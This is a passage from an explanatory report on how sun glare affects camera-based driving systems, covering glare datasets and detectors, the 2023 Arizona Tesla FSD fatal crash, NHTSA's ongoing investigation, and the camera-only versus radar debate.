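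This is probably the most complete published treatment of flare in simulated driving scenes, but it has gaps that matter for a low sun. Liu and colleagues did not model the bright spots from reflections inside the lens, which they say can be significant when the scene has a wide range of brightness. They designed the dataset for night driving and for tunnels by day. They validated the full images of night streets only by comparing their general appearance with photographs, because measuring the light from every point of a moving street is impractical. The simulator is a tool for choosing between sensors, and Liu and colleagues used it to compare two single-shot designs. That comparison does not show whether a driving network would fail in simulated glare as it does in real glare.

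Starting from recorded drives doesn't avoid these difficulties, since neural reconstructions tend to treat flare as part of the street.

### Images of real glare, and software that detects it

Real photographs capture the physics of glare correctly, but researchers can rarely compare the same street with and without glare. The sun moves a quarter of a degree per minute, so it takes about half an hour to move 7°, and by then the traffic has changed.

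The best-known dataset, GLARE (2023), contains images of traffic signs taken in sun glare. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes four types of glare in these images: the sun alone, the sun among bright clouds, sunlight spread by clouds, and glare produced in the camera. The survey also points out two limits. Only one sign in each image is labeled, so a detector that correctly finds a second sign may appear to be wrong, and the glare is mostly in the sky rather than on the signs.

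The second limit matters because glare in these images may wash out a sign or leave it underexposed, but usually doesn't cover it. In Guo and Song's tests, moderate glare made AutoVLA's plans more dangerous only when it covered the hazard. The dataset could therefore make a detector look safer than it is in the worst case.

The most direct published measurement from actual driving is still the Munich comparison of a steering network before and after retraining on altered images. The improvement in real sun glare was large for such an inexpensive software fix, but it was measured in six low-speed drives on one street.

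A different approach is to accept that the network will fail and use other software to detect the glare, so that the car could slow down, rely on other sensors or warn the driver. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) cites several attempts, including a glare detector for the wide-angle cameras around a car and a self-supervised one from 2021. The 2021 detector was trained on images with glare added by ray tracing and image translation. Because software adds the glare, its location is already known and nobody has to outline it by hand. However, a detector trained this way also learns any mistakes in the simulated glare.

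Even an accurate detector can be hard to use as a warning, because dangerous glare is rare. Suppose it occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangerous minutes or react to them later.

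The timing of a warning matters just as much. At 108 km/h, a car travels 75 metres during a driver's 2.5-second reaction time and another 64 metres while braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver needs a warning at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. The US investigation is largely about whether Tesla's software warns drivers early enough.

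### The Arizona crash and the first stage of the investigation

Tesla calls its most advanced driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the versions under investigation require a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. They use only cameras to detect the road ahead.

A crash on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 brought glare to the regulator's attention. According to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, an earlier collision had closed one lane, and two people from a Toyota 4Runner had stopped to direct traffic around it. A Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the crash.

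The state police say the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, while the regulator dates it to 28 November. Both may be right, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Glare can therefore also impair the human that a driving system relies on as its backup. If a camera failed in one low-sun encounter out of 1,000 and a driver in one out of 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in 100,000 encounters. But the camera and the driver face the same sun through the same windscreen. If the driver is always dazzled when the camera is, the backup adds no protection and both fail together once in 1,000 encounters.

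Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under an order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving features. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. The Arizona crash was the only fatal one, and one other involved a reported injury.

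From the start, NHTSA grouped sun glare with fog and airborne dust. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in November 2024, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keep the software from correctly classifying objects or the path ahead. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, and headlights can deal with darkness. A footnote adds exposure compensation as the remedy for light shining into the camera. Exposure compensation is only a partial remedy, because a shorter exposure can prevent saturation but does not change the contrast of a lane line veiled by glare.

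### What the regulator has reported so far

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death and one injury, and the estimated number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, describes what the investigators had learned.

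In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the software either never detected a vehicle ahead in its path or lost track of it.

NHTSA's broader conclusion is more cautious than these observations about individual crashes. It writes that the data "raise concerns" that the software fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver properly, but it has not found a defect in the vehicles. Its files also do not break down the nine crashes by glare, fog and dust, so they do not support describing all nine as glare crashes.

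Much of the case concerns what Tesla calls degradation detection, software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor. Tesla introduced it when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the Arizona crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is the only published estimate of the update's effect on these crashes, and it is a weak one. It comes from the manufacturer, "affected" does not mean "prevented", and the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six crashes.

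The count of nine is probably incomplete. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with the software engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

The files also lack the data needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for the monthly distance driven with each of Tesla's driving modes, but not for the distance driven in glare, which Tesla may not know. Without that figure, nine crashes could reflect either a serious weakness or a great deal of driving into the sun. A fair comparison with human drivers, who also crash in glare, would need their crash rate under the same conditions.

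The official description of the problem has narrowed. In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to detect poor visibility fully or respond to it appropriately. By 2026, it was a failure of the degradation detection system to notice poor visibility and warn the driver. A car that warns the driver promptly but then drives badly would have the first defect but not the second. The narrower defect may be easier to prove, but proving it or ruling it out would not settle whether cameras alone are good enough.

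### The July 2026 questions

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests, some of them for measurements that are missing from the research literature. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects, with separate answers for clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight (request 8). It also asks how long the system takes to recognise each condition and alert the driver (request 7), how often the detection software is right and wrong, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training data (both request 15).

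NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks which changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the software to miss more real hazards. There are good reasons to reduce false alarms, as the example of the 999 unnecessary warnings shows. On the same day, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed a separate investigation into Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Missing a stopped car is much more dangerous than braking for nothing, so a change that reduces unnecessary braking at the risk of missing more hazards needs good evidence.

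In April 2025 Tesla also said that a hardware or software improvement it calls direct photon counting eliminates its cameras' loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the vehicles that have it. If the term means that the network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image, it could help considerably with exposure. The lane line that was 5 levels brighter than the asphalt in an 8-bit image would be 82 levels brighter in a 12-bit one. But raw values still include the veil of scattered light, and a saturated pixel is still saturated. Tesla's claim is therefore much stronger than the physics supports, unless the company has also changed the optics.

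The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Musk replied to a video post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities or that they were responsible for stepping in.

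Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about photon counting, individual crashes and false alarms. Tesla can ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the most useful figures may never become public.

*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, still treated the investigation as under way on 5 December 2026. The article is a poor source on its own, but it agrees with the official record, which shows neither a closure nor a recall in this case.

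Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla settled the lawsuit over the woman's death, so that case will not produce a court ruling on the technology either. A settlement is not an admission that the software was at fault. The article also reports that Tesla says it has changed cameras on older vehicles. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further deaths in federal records and notes that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. A record that a system was engaged doesn't show that the system, or glare, caused the crash.

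### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), some Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk later defended the decision in private messages to Electrek's editor: "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise."

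A valid argument behind this is that ordinary automotive radar has poor resolution, particularly in height. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so an antenna 5 centimetres tall can separate objects only if they are at least about 4.5° apart. At 100 metres that is nearly 8 metres, so a stopped car and a bridge 5 metres above the road can look like one object. Software that relies on the radar may therefore brake for bridges, while software that discounts it gets little help from it when there really is a stopped car.

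But adding a poor sensor makes an estimate worse only if the software gives it too much weight. Suppose a camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is typically off by 1 metre and a radar's by 3 metres, and that the errors are independent. (Radar often measures distance better than a camera, so these numbers favour Tesla's side.) In glare, the camera's typical error rises to 10 metres.

| Method | Typical error, clear | Typical error, glare |
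|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Plain average of the two | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Weights chosen for clear conditions | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
| Weights adjusted to the conditions | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

In clear conditions, averaging the camera and radar equally is worse than using the camera alone, as Musk's argument would predict. The best weights, 90% camera and 10% radar, are only very slightly better than the camera alone. In glare, radar helps a lot, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable. If it keeps the clear-weather weights, most of the benefit is lost. Even with radar, Tesla would therefore still have needed good degradation detection, which is the part of its software that NHTSA is examining.

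The stronger argument for a second kind of sensor is that it fails at different times. Radar emits its own signal and is almost unaffected by sunlight. Its waves pass through fog and most dust because they are far longer than the width of the droplets and grains. Lidar also emits its own light and has much finer resolution than ordinary radar. Sunlight adds some noise to lidar measurements but doesn't spread across the whole scene as it does in a camera. Fog and dust cause lidar more trouble because they scatter its beam. Lidar would therefore be a good second sensor in glare and a weaker one in fog, which is another reason to count glare and fog crashes separately.

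Neither sensor can read a painted line or a traffic light as a camera does. They could have helped detect the stopped vehicle in Arizona, but they would be less help to a network that loses track of its lane in sun glare.

In the same messages, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. An antenna that is effectively 20 centimetres tall would separate objects 2 metres apart at 100 metres, enough to tell the car from the bridge. Both sides therefore accept that more information could help in principle, and the remaining dispute is about cost, complexity, and whether the software can combine the sensors without new errors.

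An internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us" might add some evidence. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the first stage of the investigation, and the agency has asked for the tests and communications behind it. NHTSA says the paper appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that the cameras missed, but the paper is not public and Electrek is guessing from the title. It could equally describe a handful of cases, a proposal that later tests did not support, or a problem that Tesla has since fixed.
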